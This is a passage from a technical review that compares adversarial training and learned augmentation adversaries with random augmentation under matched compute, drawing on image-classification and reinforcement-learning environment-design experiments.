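with $c_k$ between 0.23 and 1.41 times $\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}$. Training on the worst copy thus adds a penalty on the gradient norm, which pushes the model towards settings where small changes to the input barely move the loss.

The expected average loss is the same for one random copy as for eight, so adding copies in a random-copies arm makes each update less noisy but leaves the objective unchanged. In a worst-of-k arm, adding copies also changes the objective, though only slowly. If an arm with eight random copies beats an arm with one, the calculation suggests that the gain comes from better optimisation rather than from a stricter robustness objective.

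Averaging over random copies still changes the loss, because the $O(\sigma^2)$ term remains. Rajput and colleagues cite Bishop's 1995 proof that training with noise amounts, on average, to adding a smoothness penalty. For Gaussian noise, the $O(\sigma^2)$ term is $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, one for each input dimension. With 3,072 dimensions, the term may not be negligible even when $\sigma$ is small.

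Between the average and the maximum lies a method from Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*. It trains on all the copies but gives copy $i$, with loss $L_i$, the weight

$$p_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\lambda}}.$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives every copy almost the same weight, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the copy with the highest loss. At $\lambda=1$, two copies with losses of 1 and 2 get weights of 27 and 73 per cent. Varying $\lambda$ could be a useful control because it changes the emphasis on hard copies without changing the amount of computation or the number of copies the model learns from.

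### Three dimensions and 3,072

The worst of $k$ random copies raises the loss much less than a real adversary does. Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. An adversary allowed a change of that length would make it entirely along the gradient $g$, raising the loss by about $\sigma\sqrt d\,\lVert g\rVert$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, $\sqrt{3{,}072}$ is about 55, so the adversary raises the loss by about $55\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. The worst of 10 random copies raises it by about $1.5\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert$, and the worst of 1,000 by about $3.2\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert$.

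In three dimensions, if a random step has a fixed length and a uniformly random direction, its component along the gradient is equally likely to be anywhere from minus to plus that length. The best of $k$ draws then achieves on average $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of what the adversary does.

| Random draws | Share of the adversary's effect, 3 dimensions | Share of the adversary's effect, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
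| 4 | 60% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 2.8% |
| 21 | 91% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 5.8% |

With 21 draws, which match the compute of ten-step PGD, random search comes close to the adversary's effect in three dimensions but achieves almost none of it in 3,072. The upper bound on $c_k$ implies that random search would need at least $10^{166}$ draws to reach half of the adversary's effect in 3,072 dimensions, which agrees with the margin calculation.

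A linear model doesn't need ten attack steps, because a single gradient already gives the worst direction. A one-step attack uses as much compute per update as training on the worst of three random copies, but it raises the loss about 65 times as much as that copy does.

Most of the experiments with PGD limit the change to each pixel, which leads to much the same ratio. If every pixel value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, the effects of random signs mostly cancel, while an adversary can choose each sign to raise the loss. When the gradient's entries are similar in size, the adversary's effect is again about 55 times the typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014, when they called zero-mean noise "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples. They described adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among noisy inputs.

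*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an intermediate case, in which the adversary can search freely within a randomly chosen set of $q$ directions. For a linear classifier, this adversary needs a change about $\sqrt{d/q}$ times as long as an unrestricted adversary would. If $q$ is 1 per cent of $d$, the factor is only 10, so searching even a small part of the input space can succeed with a much smaller change than a single random direction would need. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

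Rotation and shift have three parameters, but they are not small steps, and the loss may rise and fall several times as an image turns, so the figures for three dimensions are only a rough guide. A more general reason to expect random search to work is that a few draws can cover a small space. Suppose the worst alteration lies at one extreme of all three ranges, and that anything in the nearer half of each range does almost as much damage. One draw in eight falls in that region, so 10 draws have a 74 per cent chance of finding it and 21 draws have a 94 per cent chance. With 3,072 parameters, the chance for one draw would be $2^{-3072}$. The small space also allowed Engstrom and colleagues to test a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every image, while no comparable grid exists for pixel noise.

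For a small set of alterations, even the choice between average and worst case may matter less than it seems. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that if some model has zero loss on every example, the same models minimise the average loss and the maximum loss. Focusing on hard examples then mainly saves time. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their method fits all $N$ examples in about $N+C$ steps, where $C$ is the most mistakes that a learner can make on any sequence of the examples. Ordinary stochastic training needs about $N\times C$ steps. With 775 altered versions of an image and $C=100$, that is roughly 900 steps instead of 77,500. A random-copies arm should therefore catch up eventually, but it may need a large compute budget.

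### The prediction and the evidence for it

These results suggest, though none of the papers proves it, that extra random copies can replace an adversary when the set of alterations has few dimensions, especially if training selects the worst copies. If the set has many dimensions, no realistic budget of random copies would be enough. The dimension count here is the number of independent directions the alterations can take, not the number of settings a program exposes.

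Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested the high-dimensional half of this on trained networks. They first prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from an input, a random point within a distance $\rho$ of the input falls on the other side with probability at most

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

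They then trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of the test images. For each of those images they drew 2,000 random changes, limited in size to a multiple of the successful attack's. With the limit at twice the attack's size, at least one of the 2,000 changes fooled the network on 0.17 per cent of the images. The share rose to 2.57 per cent at five times the size and 40.57 per cent at ten times.

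The theory predicts the order of difficulty correctly but underestimates how often random noise succeeds. At ten times the size, the flat-boundary formula gives a success rate of one in ten million per draw, or 0.02 per cent over 2,000 draws, and the networks failed about 2,000 times as often. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may have missed shorter routes to them, so random noise can evidently do more damage than linear theory suggests, though it is still much less effective than using a gradient. Sutton and colleagues also tried noise during training and found that even large amounts barely reduced vulnerability to attacks while greatly reducing accuracy. They suggest that random augmentation may need some reduction of the data's dimension before it helps, which fits the prediction well.

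They also describe an exception: if typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, random noise can keep a constant chance of crossing it. The gap between random and adversarial changes therefore depends on the margin as well as the dimension. This case may be rare in practice, because such a classifier would be fragile in ordinary use.

One set of experiments conflicts with this prediction. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) reports that training with more random perturbations per image raised accuracy under PGD by more than 20 per cent on MNIST, 47 per cent on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 30 per cent on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, 20 perturbations per image brought accuracy under PGD to 80.32 per cent. The first-order calculation cannot explain gains of this size. They might come from noise large enough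 for the second-order term to matter, or from an attack too weak to find the worst changes. Until someone repeats the comparison with stronger attacks and a PGD-trained model given equal compute, the prediction remains tentative for pixel noise.

The prediction also depends on whether the experimenter tests robustness to most perturbations or to all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a middle ground in which a model has to resist most perturbations instead of all of them. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a proof that the loss of ordinary accuracy from requiring this weaker robustness vanishes as the dimension grows, while the loss from requiring worst-case robustness does not. The best ordinary model in this setting already resists most random changes, so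 training on random copies adds little. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, reports that when data is limited, training on random perturbations has the same theoretical error bounds as standard training, because it is a form of data augmentation.

Most of this theory describes finished models or single steps, not how a model changes during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, gives exact learning curves for linear and closely related models that see each example once. For linear regression on data from a single Gaussian class, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training in which the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights adjust automatically. If training converges, it reaches the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty of that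 kind. A plain arm with the right penalty would reach the same solution with no adversary and no copies, so in this setting tuning the plain arm matters more than its number of copies.

The equivalence probably doesn't carry over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues note that even in logistic regression, the adversary's penalty can fade once the model classifies an example confidently, whereas an ordinary weight penalty doesn't. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training that could change each pixel by up to 0.25. A weight penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5 per cent error on the training data, and weaker penalties brought no benefit.

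## Learned adversaries compared with random sampling

Theory suggests that randomly altered copies can replace an adversary when the permitted alterations have few dimensions. Rotations and brightness changes are examples, because an operation and a strength setting fully specify each one. Several groups have compared learned adversaries with random sampling from a list of such operations, sometimes with equal numbers of copies. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so their experiments show how to control for compute but not whether an adversary makes a model more robust.

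### A four-arm experiment on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network as the adversary. It outputs augmentation policies, each made up of five pairs of image operations with a strength for each operation. With 16 operations and ten strengths, 25,600 pairs are possible. The network generates eight new policies at the start of every epoch. Training uses batch augmentation with eight copies of each image, and each copy is altered under a different policy.

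Gradients cannot pass through operations such as inverting the colours, so the researchers updated the adversary by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each policy. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the adversary gave to policy $m$, and let $\tilde L_m$ be the classifier's loss under that policy, averaged over an epoch and normalised across the $M=8$ policies. The adversary's parameters $\phi$ then move in the direction

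$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde L_m\,\nabla_\phi \log p_m ,$$

which makes policies with high losses more likely in the next epoch. Over the course of training, the alterations gradually became stronger.

To find out how much each part of the method contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in four ways.

| Copies per image | Alterations | Learning-rate schedule | Test error (%) | Improvement on the row above |
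|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Step | 23.69 | – |
| 8 | Standard | Cosine | 22.70 | 0.99 |
| 8 | Random policies | Cosine | 21.68 | 1.02 |
| 8 | Adversarial policies | Cosine | 20.60 | 1.08 |

The random-policy arm has the same number of copies as the adversarial arm and almost the same compute, so the adversary accounts for 1.08 points of the 3.09-point gain, about a third. The final figure varied by about 0.15 points over five runs, so the 1.08 is unlikely to be noise.

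The first step is harder to interpret because the learning-rate schedule changed along with the number of copies. A step schedule cuts the learning rate at set times, while a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. The plain figure may also come from another laboratory, since Zhang and colleagues note that they took baseline results from earlier papers. Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, trained the same network on one copy per image with a step schedule and got an error of 22.80 per cent, almost the same as the 22.70 for eight standard copies. They trained for longer (270 epochs against 120) and included some colour changes, but their network saw only 270 copies of each image instead of 960. The training setup may therefore account for as much of the 0.99-point difference as the extra copies do.

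Another experiment in the same paper comes close to testing a frozen adversary, which the four arms don't include. Zhang and colleagues recorded the policies from a ResNet-50 run and reused them to train other networks, so the adversary could no longer respond to the network being trained. For ResNet-50-D, a modified version of the network, test error on ImageNet was 22.84 per cent with plain training, 20.20 with the recorded policies and 20.00 with a live adversary. For the larger ResNet-200, the figures were 21.52, 19.05 and 18.68. The recorded policies gave roughly nine-tenths of the live adversary's gain. They did less well on CIFAR-100, where the error was 16.48 per cent against 15.49 with a live adversary, but that test changed the dataset as well as the network.

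It isn't clear whether the runs with recorded policies also used eight copies. If they did, adapting to the current network added only 0.2 to 0.4 points on ImageNet. If they used fewer, some of that difference could come from the extra compute in the adaptive runs.

### Eight times dearer or twelve times cheaper

The adversarial method takes 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with 160 for ordinary training. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, that is still about one-twelfth of the 15,160 GPU-hours that AutoAugment takes. AutoAugment is an earlier method that searches for a good fixed policy by training thousands of small networks, and this search accounts for 15,000 of its GPU-hours.

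That comparison assumes that every user repeats the search, but anyone can reuse a published policy. For someone who runs the search once and trains $n$ networks, AutoAugment takes $15{,}000+160n$ hours and the adversarial method takes $1{,}280n$, so AutoAugment takes fewer hours in total if $n$ is at least 14. However, AutoAugment's test error was higher, at 22.37 per cent.

The comparison of running times has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues list one day for their own run and one day for AutoAugment's final training. On the 64 GPUs they used for the estimate, their run's 1,280 GPU-hours would take 20 hours, but AutoAugment's 160 would take only two and a half. The two runs take equally long only if AutoAugment's training gets an eighth of the hardware.

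### The same budget with uniform random sampling

Müller and Hutter's method, TrivialAugment, requires no search or tuning. For each image, it picks one of 14 operations and a strength at random, then applies the operation at that strength. To compare it with the adversary, Müller and Hutter rebuilt the eight-copy setup for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They had no access to the adversary's code, so they used the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues had published.

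Together with their one-copy runs, this gives four levels of accuracy for Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large image network.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, standard alterations | 97.03 | 82.22 |
| One copy, random operations | 97.46 | 84.33 |
| Eight copies, random operations | 98.04 | 84.62 |
| Eight copies, adversarial policies | 98.10 | 84.51 |

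On CIFAR-100, more varied alterations account for almost the whole gain, and seven further copies add only 0.29 points. On CIFAR-10, the extra copies matter more than the variety. On both datasets, any difference the adversary makes is within the uncertainty in the figures, which is between about 0.05 and 0.2 points.

Shake-Shake, another type of network, gave the same result. Random sampling reached 98.12 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86.02 on CIFAR-100, while the adversary reached 98.15 and 85.90. With one random copy per image, the same network reached 98.21 and 86.19, slightly better than either eight-copy method. That run used a third of the compute, even though it lasted 1,600 epochs instead of 600. It also had different settings for the learning rate and weight penalty, so extra copies may help less than a well-chosen schedule.

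The eight-copy comparison matches the two methods' budgets well, but their image alterations less closely. TrivialAugment could rotate an image by up to 135 degrees, compared with the usual 30, and allowed much larger shifts and distortions. Zhang and colleagues kept their alterations moderate so that adversarial training would converge. In Müller and Hutter's one-copy runs, the wider ranges raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 83.54 to 84.33 per cent, so the adversary might have scored higher than TrivialAugment on that dataset if both had used the same ranges. On CIFAR-10, the wider ranges made no difference with one copy, and the two methods still tied with eight.

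The learning-rate schedule for Wide-ResNet-28-10 also differed. Zhang and colleagues used a step schedule, and Müller and Hutter appear to have used a cosine one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a practitioner can do without this adversary on CIFAR, but weaker evidence that the adversary has no effect.

### Why ImageNet and CIFAR gave different answers

The gap between the adversary and random sampling was 1.08 points on ImageNet and almost zero on CIFAR, which could reflect a real difference between the datasets. ImageNet has a thousand classes and a much higher error rate, which leaves more room for improvement. But CIFAR-100 also left room for improvement, with an error of about 15 per cent, and the adversary did no better than random sampling there.

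The random arm on ImageNet may also have been weak, because it drew from the adversary's moderate strengths. Müller and Hutter did not run eight copies on ImageNet, but with one random copy per image their ResNet-50 had an error of 21.93 per cent, close to the 21.68 per cent that Zhang and colleagues got with eight. The training lengths again differ, at 270 and 120 epochs respectively. Eight copies from the wider ranges might have narrowed the adversary's lead, and running that experiment would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

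The learned adversary may also not have been very adversarial. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with an exact search. After each epoch, the search computed the average training-set loss under every available policy and selected the policy with the highest loss for the next epoch. With one copy per image, this lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100 compared with standard augmentation, while random policies raised it by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

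The exact search used one of the two highest strength settings 77 per cent of the time, and chose rotation, inversion or brightness in more than half of cases. The learned adversary used those strengths less than 30 per cent of the time and spread its choices fairly evenly over the operations. Blaas and colleagues suggest that the learned adversary worked because it stayed close to random sampling while the alterations slowly became harder. The success of the recorded policies on ImageNet fits this explanation, since a recorded policy keeps the rising difficulty but does not adapt to the new network.

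Their experiment does not completely isolate the effect of difficulty, because the exact search applied a single policy to the whole dataset for an epoch, which also removed most of the variety. They also tried four schedules that mixed easy and hard policies, with up to two copies per image. On CIFAR-10, the best schedule gained 0.9 points, while two random copies gained 0.8. On CIFAR-100, the best schedule gained 1.2 points, while two random copies gained 1.8. None of these papers trained on random policies whose strength rises at the same rate as the adversary's, which would separate the effect of rising difficulty from the effect of the adversary on ImageNet.

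### MaxUp and its baselines

The experiments on MaxUp, the worst-of-k method of Gong and colleagues, used fewer controls. On CIFAR, the baseline trained on one random copy per image, while MaxUp trained on the worst of ten for Wide-ResNet-28-10 and the worst of four for the other networks. Both arms ran for 200 epochs and learned from one copy per image at each step, so they had about the same number of updates and learned from about the same number of copies. However, MaxUp used about twice as much compute as the baseline with four copies and four times as much with ten.

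On CIFAR-100, accuracy depended on the number of copies as follows.

| Copies to choose from | Approximate compute | ResNet-110 (%) | Wide-ResNet-28-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × | 73.64 | 81.59 |
| 4 | 2 × | 75.26 | 81.82 |
| 10 | 4 × | 75.19 | 82.48 |
| 20 | 7.3 × | 74.37 | 82.43 |

ResNet-110 did worse with 20 copies than with four, even though training took more than three times the compute. More compute therefore does not guarantee a better result with this method, but the table doesn't show how well a random-copies arm would have done with the same compute. Averaging over two copies takes as much compute as choosing the worst of four, and averaging over four takes as much as choosing the worst of ten, but the experiment included neither averaging arm.

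The missing arms could matter, because some of MaxUp's gain on CIFAR could plausibly come from compute. In Blaas and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs with Wide-ResNet-28-10, a second random copy raised accuracy by 0.5 points with twice the compute. MaxUp with four copies gained 0.23 points on the same type of network with about the same increase in compute. This comparison is rough and doesn't show that averaging is better, since the two groups used different alterations and training settings.

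On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues used MaxUp to fine-tune networks that were already trained. ResNets and small mobile networks received 20 epochs of fine-tuning, and their accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than that of the same networks trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another. Gong and colleagues do not say whether the CutMix networks also received 20 more epochs. For the two largest networks, the gain was 0.23 points, and the MaxUp and CutMix results both carry a note about five epochs of fine-tuning, which suggests that they received equal amounts.

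Extra compute is less likely to explain the gains in the language-model experiments, where MaxUp chose the worse of two copies and used about a third more compute than ordinary training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 55.01 to 54.27 on one dataset and from 61.34 to 60.19 on another. Even so, a baseline with a third more training would have been easy to add.

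### Adversaries that build training environments

A similar comparison arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error in simulated environments called levels, such as mazes or stretches of rough ground. The designer can generate levels at random, which researchers call domain randomisation, or train an adversary to build them. An adversary trained only to make the agent fail tends to build impossible levels, from which the agent learns nothing.

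PAIRED, a method from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoids this by training a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the adversary's reward is an estimate of regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best return of the antagonist} - \text{average return of the main agent}.$$

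If a level is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest for levels that the antagonist can solve and the main agent cannot. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random levels. But the antagonist needs its own simulated experience, so a random baseline that matches only the main agent's number of steps gets half as much simulation in total.

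Later researchers found that much of the benefit was available without a learned builder. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) generated levels at random, scored them by estimated regret, and replayed those with the highest scores. This is close to worst-of-k training, since the levels are drawn at random and then selected using the current model. The agent did better when it trained only on the replayed levels and the others were used just for scoring, even though this meant training on less data. In a car-racing simulation, PAIRED's adversary often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposes remedies such as rewarding more varied behaviour and having one agent imitate the other, and reports results comparable with those of replay.

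*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) then found that the replay methods did not beat random levels in a simulation where several robots navigate around obstacles. The usual estimates of regret tracked the agent's success rate, so the methods kept replaying levels that the agent had already mastered. In the single-robot version, agents solved the stored levels 84 to 97 per cent of the time on average.

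Their alternative also starts from random levels. It has the agent attempt thousands of them, estimates the success rate $p$ on each, and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, which is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and largest for levels it solves half the time. The method beat random levels in all four domains they tested. In the single-robot task, the methods had similar success rates over all levels, and the advantage appeared on each method's worst levels. Choosing the hardest levels worked about as well when the researchers excluded unsolvable ones, but badly when they did not.

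Rutherford and colleagues matched budgets differently across domains. For the single-robot task and one set of grid worlds, they gave their method fewer updates so that it took about as long as an existing replay method. In a maze domain, the updates were equal and the extra attempts took almost no time. For several robots, where the case against the earlier methods was clearest, they matched only updates. On one type of processor, their method took just over 25 hours per run, compared with just over 18 for ACCEL, a replay method that also edits the stored levels. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gain, because they tuned the learning algorithm for random levels and gave their own method fewer tuning runs than its rivals. They did not include PAIRED, so their experiments compare only ways of selecting random levels and do not test a learned builder against random sampling.

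Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots on uneven ground with 14 methods, using five runs for each combination of robot and method. Every method got the same number of environment steps, 300 million for one robot and a billion for each of the others. This total included the steps that replay methods used to score levels, but not the steps taken by PAIRED's antagonist. PAIRED therefore simulated twice as many steps and took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long.

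The experiments included two kinds of random baseline. One sampled terrain uniformly from the full range, which was often too hard, and the other used easier terrain, either throughout or mixed with hard terrain. The success rates below are for terrain types that no method trained on. The method in the last column replaces PAIRED's learned builder with edited random levels but keeps the antagonist and the regret score.

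| Robot | Random, full range (%) | Random, mixed difficulty (%) | PAIRED (%) | PAIRED with edited random levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5 | 58.5 | 50.4 | 58.4 |
| Go1 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Go2 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 29.6 |
| Barkour vB | 22.3 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 32.2 |
| Spot | 9.9 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 21.0 |

PAIRED beats full-range random sampling on three robots, but it beats mixed-difficulty sampling only on Spot. Changing the distribution of random levels therefore reverses the conclusion for Go1 and Barkour vB without using more compute. PAIRED lost on these two robots despite using more simulation, which strengthens the evidence against it. With the same total simulation, random sampling would have trained for twice as long and probably done better, since success rates on both robots were still rising when training stopped.

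Replacing the learned builder improved PAIRED's result on every robot, which suggests that its main weakness was the builder rather than the regret score. Spot is the exception to the pattern, since both versions of PAIRED beat random sampling there. Success on Spot levelled off early in training, so training the random arm for twice as many steps would probably not have closed the gap.

Adapting to the learner can also help without an adversary. Gilewicz and colleagues compared random levels of mixed difficulty with a simple rule from robotics practice, which makes the ground harder when at least half of the robots succeed and easier when they fall well short. Both methods had the same number of steps and about the same running time. On Barkour vB, success on unfamiliar terrain was 42.8 per cent with the rule and 34.2 per cent with random levels. On Go1, it was 45.8 per cent with the rule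 and 42.5 per cent with random levels. The rule made almost no difference on the other three robots.

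## Experiments on corrupted and attacked images

In most experiments that gave both arms the same number of copies, learned adversaries did little better than random sampling. But the image experiments among them measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, and an adversary may help more when the test images are damaged. Researchers have tested this with natural corruptions such as blur and fog, with rotations and shifts, and with attacks that search for a small damaging change. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards, so the differences between arms are more informative than the accuracies.

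### Tuned Gaussian noise against a noise adversary

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Three are noise, four are blur, and the rest imitate weather or digital faults such as heavy compression. Every model gets the same corrupted images, so the test measures average error rather than worst-case error.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50. In one, they added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch, after trying a range of noise strengths. In the other, which they call adversarial noise training, a small network generated the noise and learned to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trained.

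The generator has only 983 weights and treats every pixel separately, so it can change how the noise values are distributed but cannot create patterns across pixels. A final step scales its noise to the same overall size as the Gaussian noise in the best random run, so the two arms match in noise strength. They also use the same share of clean images. In the adversarial arm, two-fifths of the noisy images use generators saved earlier in training, so that the classifier stays robust to older kinds of noise.

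| Training | Accuracy on all 15 corruptions (%) | Accuracy without the three noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, one tuned strength | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Noise adversary, no saved generators | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Noise adversary | 51.1 | 47.7 |

The last column is the fairer measure because it excludes noise corruptions, and both arms train on noise. On the remaining 12 corruptions, tuned Gaussian noise gains 4.8 points over plain training and the adversary gains 5.4, so random noise achieves about nine-tenths of the adversary's gain.

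The remaining 0.6 points may not be an effect of the adversary. Rusak and colleagues also tried generators with 12, 143, 563 and 1,403 weights, which gave accuracies of 46.6, 47.2, 47.2 and 47.0 per cent with the noise corruptions excluded. None of these is more than 0.1 points above tuned Gaussian noise, and the size used for the main results was the best of the five. On MNIST-C, a similar benchmark of corrupted digits, both methods scored 92.4 per cent.

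The lead also disappears when both arms include stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of various artworks. Averaging the published accuracies over the 12 corruptions gives 50.5 per cent for tuned Gaussian noise with stylised images and 50.6 per cent for the best adversarial combination, which used a generator that can correlate neighbouring pixels.

Adversarial noise training made the classifier more robust to noise than Gaussian training did. Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each test image until the classifier made a mistake, and recorded the median size of noise needed. For newly generated adversarial noise, the median was 31.8 after Gaussian training and 95.4 after adversarial noise training. Adversarial noise training also gave better results on Gaussian noise, with a median of 136.7 compared with 74.8 after Gaussian training. Very little of this extra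 robustness carried over to blur, weather and digital corruptions.

In another run, which comes close to a frozen-adversary arm, the researchers replaced the live generator with noise drawn at random from the learned distributions. Accuracy was again 51.1 per cent on the full test and 47.3 per cent without the noise corruptions. Their description of this run is brief, but if it means what it seems to, adapting to the current classifier added at most 0.4 points. Similarly, the ImageNet runs with recorded augmentation policies kept most of the live adversary's gain.

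The arms did not have equal compute. Gaussian training ran for 30 to 90 epochs and adversarial noise training for 80, both until the classifier stopped improving. The adversarial arm also trained a new generator every third of an epoch, which required more passes through the classifier. This extra compute favours the adversarial arm, so it can't explain why the Gaussian arm came so close.

### Noise on half of each batch

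Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Their adversary was a one-step gradient attack that could change each image separately. Every arm trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 150 epochs.

Kireev and colleagues found that a very small attack limit worked best: 0.1, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Typical corruptions in the test are more than ten times as large. The table shows Kireev and colleagues' results. The averages over the 12 corruptions other than noise are calculated from their figures for each corruption.

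| Training | All 15 corruptions (%) | Without noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| One-step adversarial training | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| AdvProp | 82.9 | 84.8 |

The adversary appears to gain 2.9 points on the full test when the random arm adds noise to every image, but it loses 1.6 points when the random arm adds noise to half of each batch. This change to the random arm reverses the result without extra compute. The adversary and the better random arm tie when the noise corruptions are excluded.

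Kireev and colleagues attribute the weakness of the all-noise arm to what they call σ-overfitting, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has almost the same length every time, about $\sigma\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values. With $\sigma=0.05$ and $d=3{,}072$, that is 2.77. A network trained only on images with noise of this length does best at that noise level and worse at levels above and below it, including on clean images. Leaving half the training images clean reduces the problem and raises the best $\sigma$ to 0.1. Mixing in clean images did not help the adversarial arm, which did not have this weakness.

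The adversarial arm again had more compute. Adversarial training took 1.3 hours and plain training took 0.8, close to the five-to-three ratio expected from counting passes for a one-step attack. Gaussian noise adds almost no time to plain training. The adversarial arm also had slightly more tuning, with eight attack limits tried compared with five noise strengths. The researchers chose the settings on the test corruptions, but the best attack limit was the same on four further corruptions.

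The explicit gradient penalty gained only 0.4 points over plain training on the 12 corruptions, compared with 3.7 for the adversary. For very small changes, adversarial training and training on the worst of several random copies both amount to adding a penalty on the gradient. If that fully explained the adversary's gain, the explicit penalty should have done about as well, so the first-order calculation leaves most of the gain here unexplained.

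AdvProp is the main evidence in this comparison that an adversary helps. It trains on clean and attacked images together but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each (normalisation rescales the values inside the network). With the noise corruptions excluded, it beats half-batch noise by 0.9 points, and more than four-fifths of that lead comes from fog. On fog, AdvProp scored 88.2 per cent, half-batch noise 78.7 and plain training 88.5, so AdvProp avoided the harm that the other methods did but didn't make the network more robust. Separate normalisation may be the reason, and training half-batch noise with it would test this. AdvProp also takes up to 50 per cent longer than the one-step arm.

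### A badly tuned adversary

Tuning the adversary matters just as much. When Kireev and colleagues limited the change to each pixel instead, training with a limit of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale gave 82.7 per cent accuracy on the full test. The usual limit of 8 gave 73.8 per cent, slightly worse than plain training. Anyone who tried only the usual limit would have concluded that training against an adversary reduces robustness to corruption.

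Earlier researchers reached that conclusion in this way. Rusak and colleagues tested publicly available adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C and found that a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 29.1 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for the plain network. For a larger network, adversarial training reduced accuracy on fog from 49.1 to 4.6 per cent. Those networks were trained against attacks much larger than those that work best for improving accuracy on corrupted images, so the result is weak evidence of what a tuned adversary can do.

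More attack steps don't necessarily help. Kireev and colleagues ran Fast PAT, which uses a ten-step attack and measures the size of a change by its effect on a network's internal activations. It took 9.4 hours on CIFAR-10 and reached at most 82.4 per cent on the full test. Their own method, a one-step attack on the internal activations, took 1.8 hours and reached 84.1 per cent.

On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, half-batch noise scored 55.2 per cent on the full corruption test, compared with 48.4 for the one-step adversary, 47.5 for plain training and 46.7 for noise on every image. Some of the large lead for half-batch noise probably comes from the noise corruptions in the test, and the network trained with it lost about three points on clean images. On stylised images, half-batch noise scored 18.9 per cent and the adversary 17.7. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions,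 half-batch noise scored 32.6 per cent and the adversary 33.2. Neither method seems to have much advantage outside the corruptions.

### An adversary on top of random augmentation

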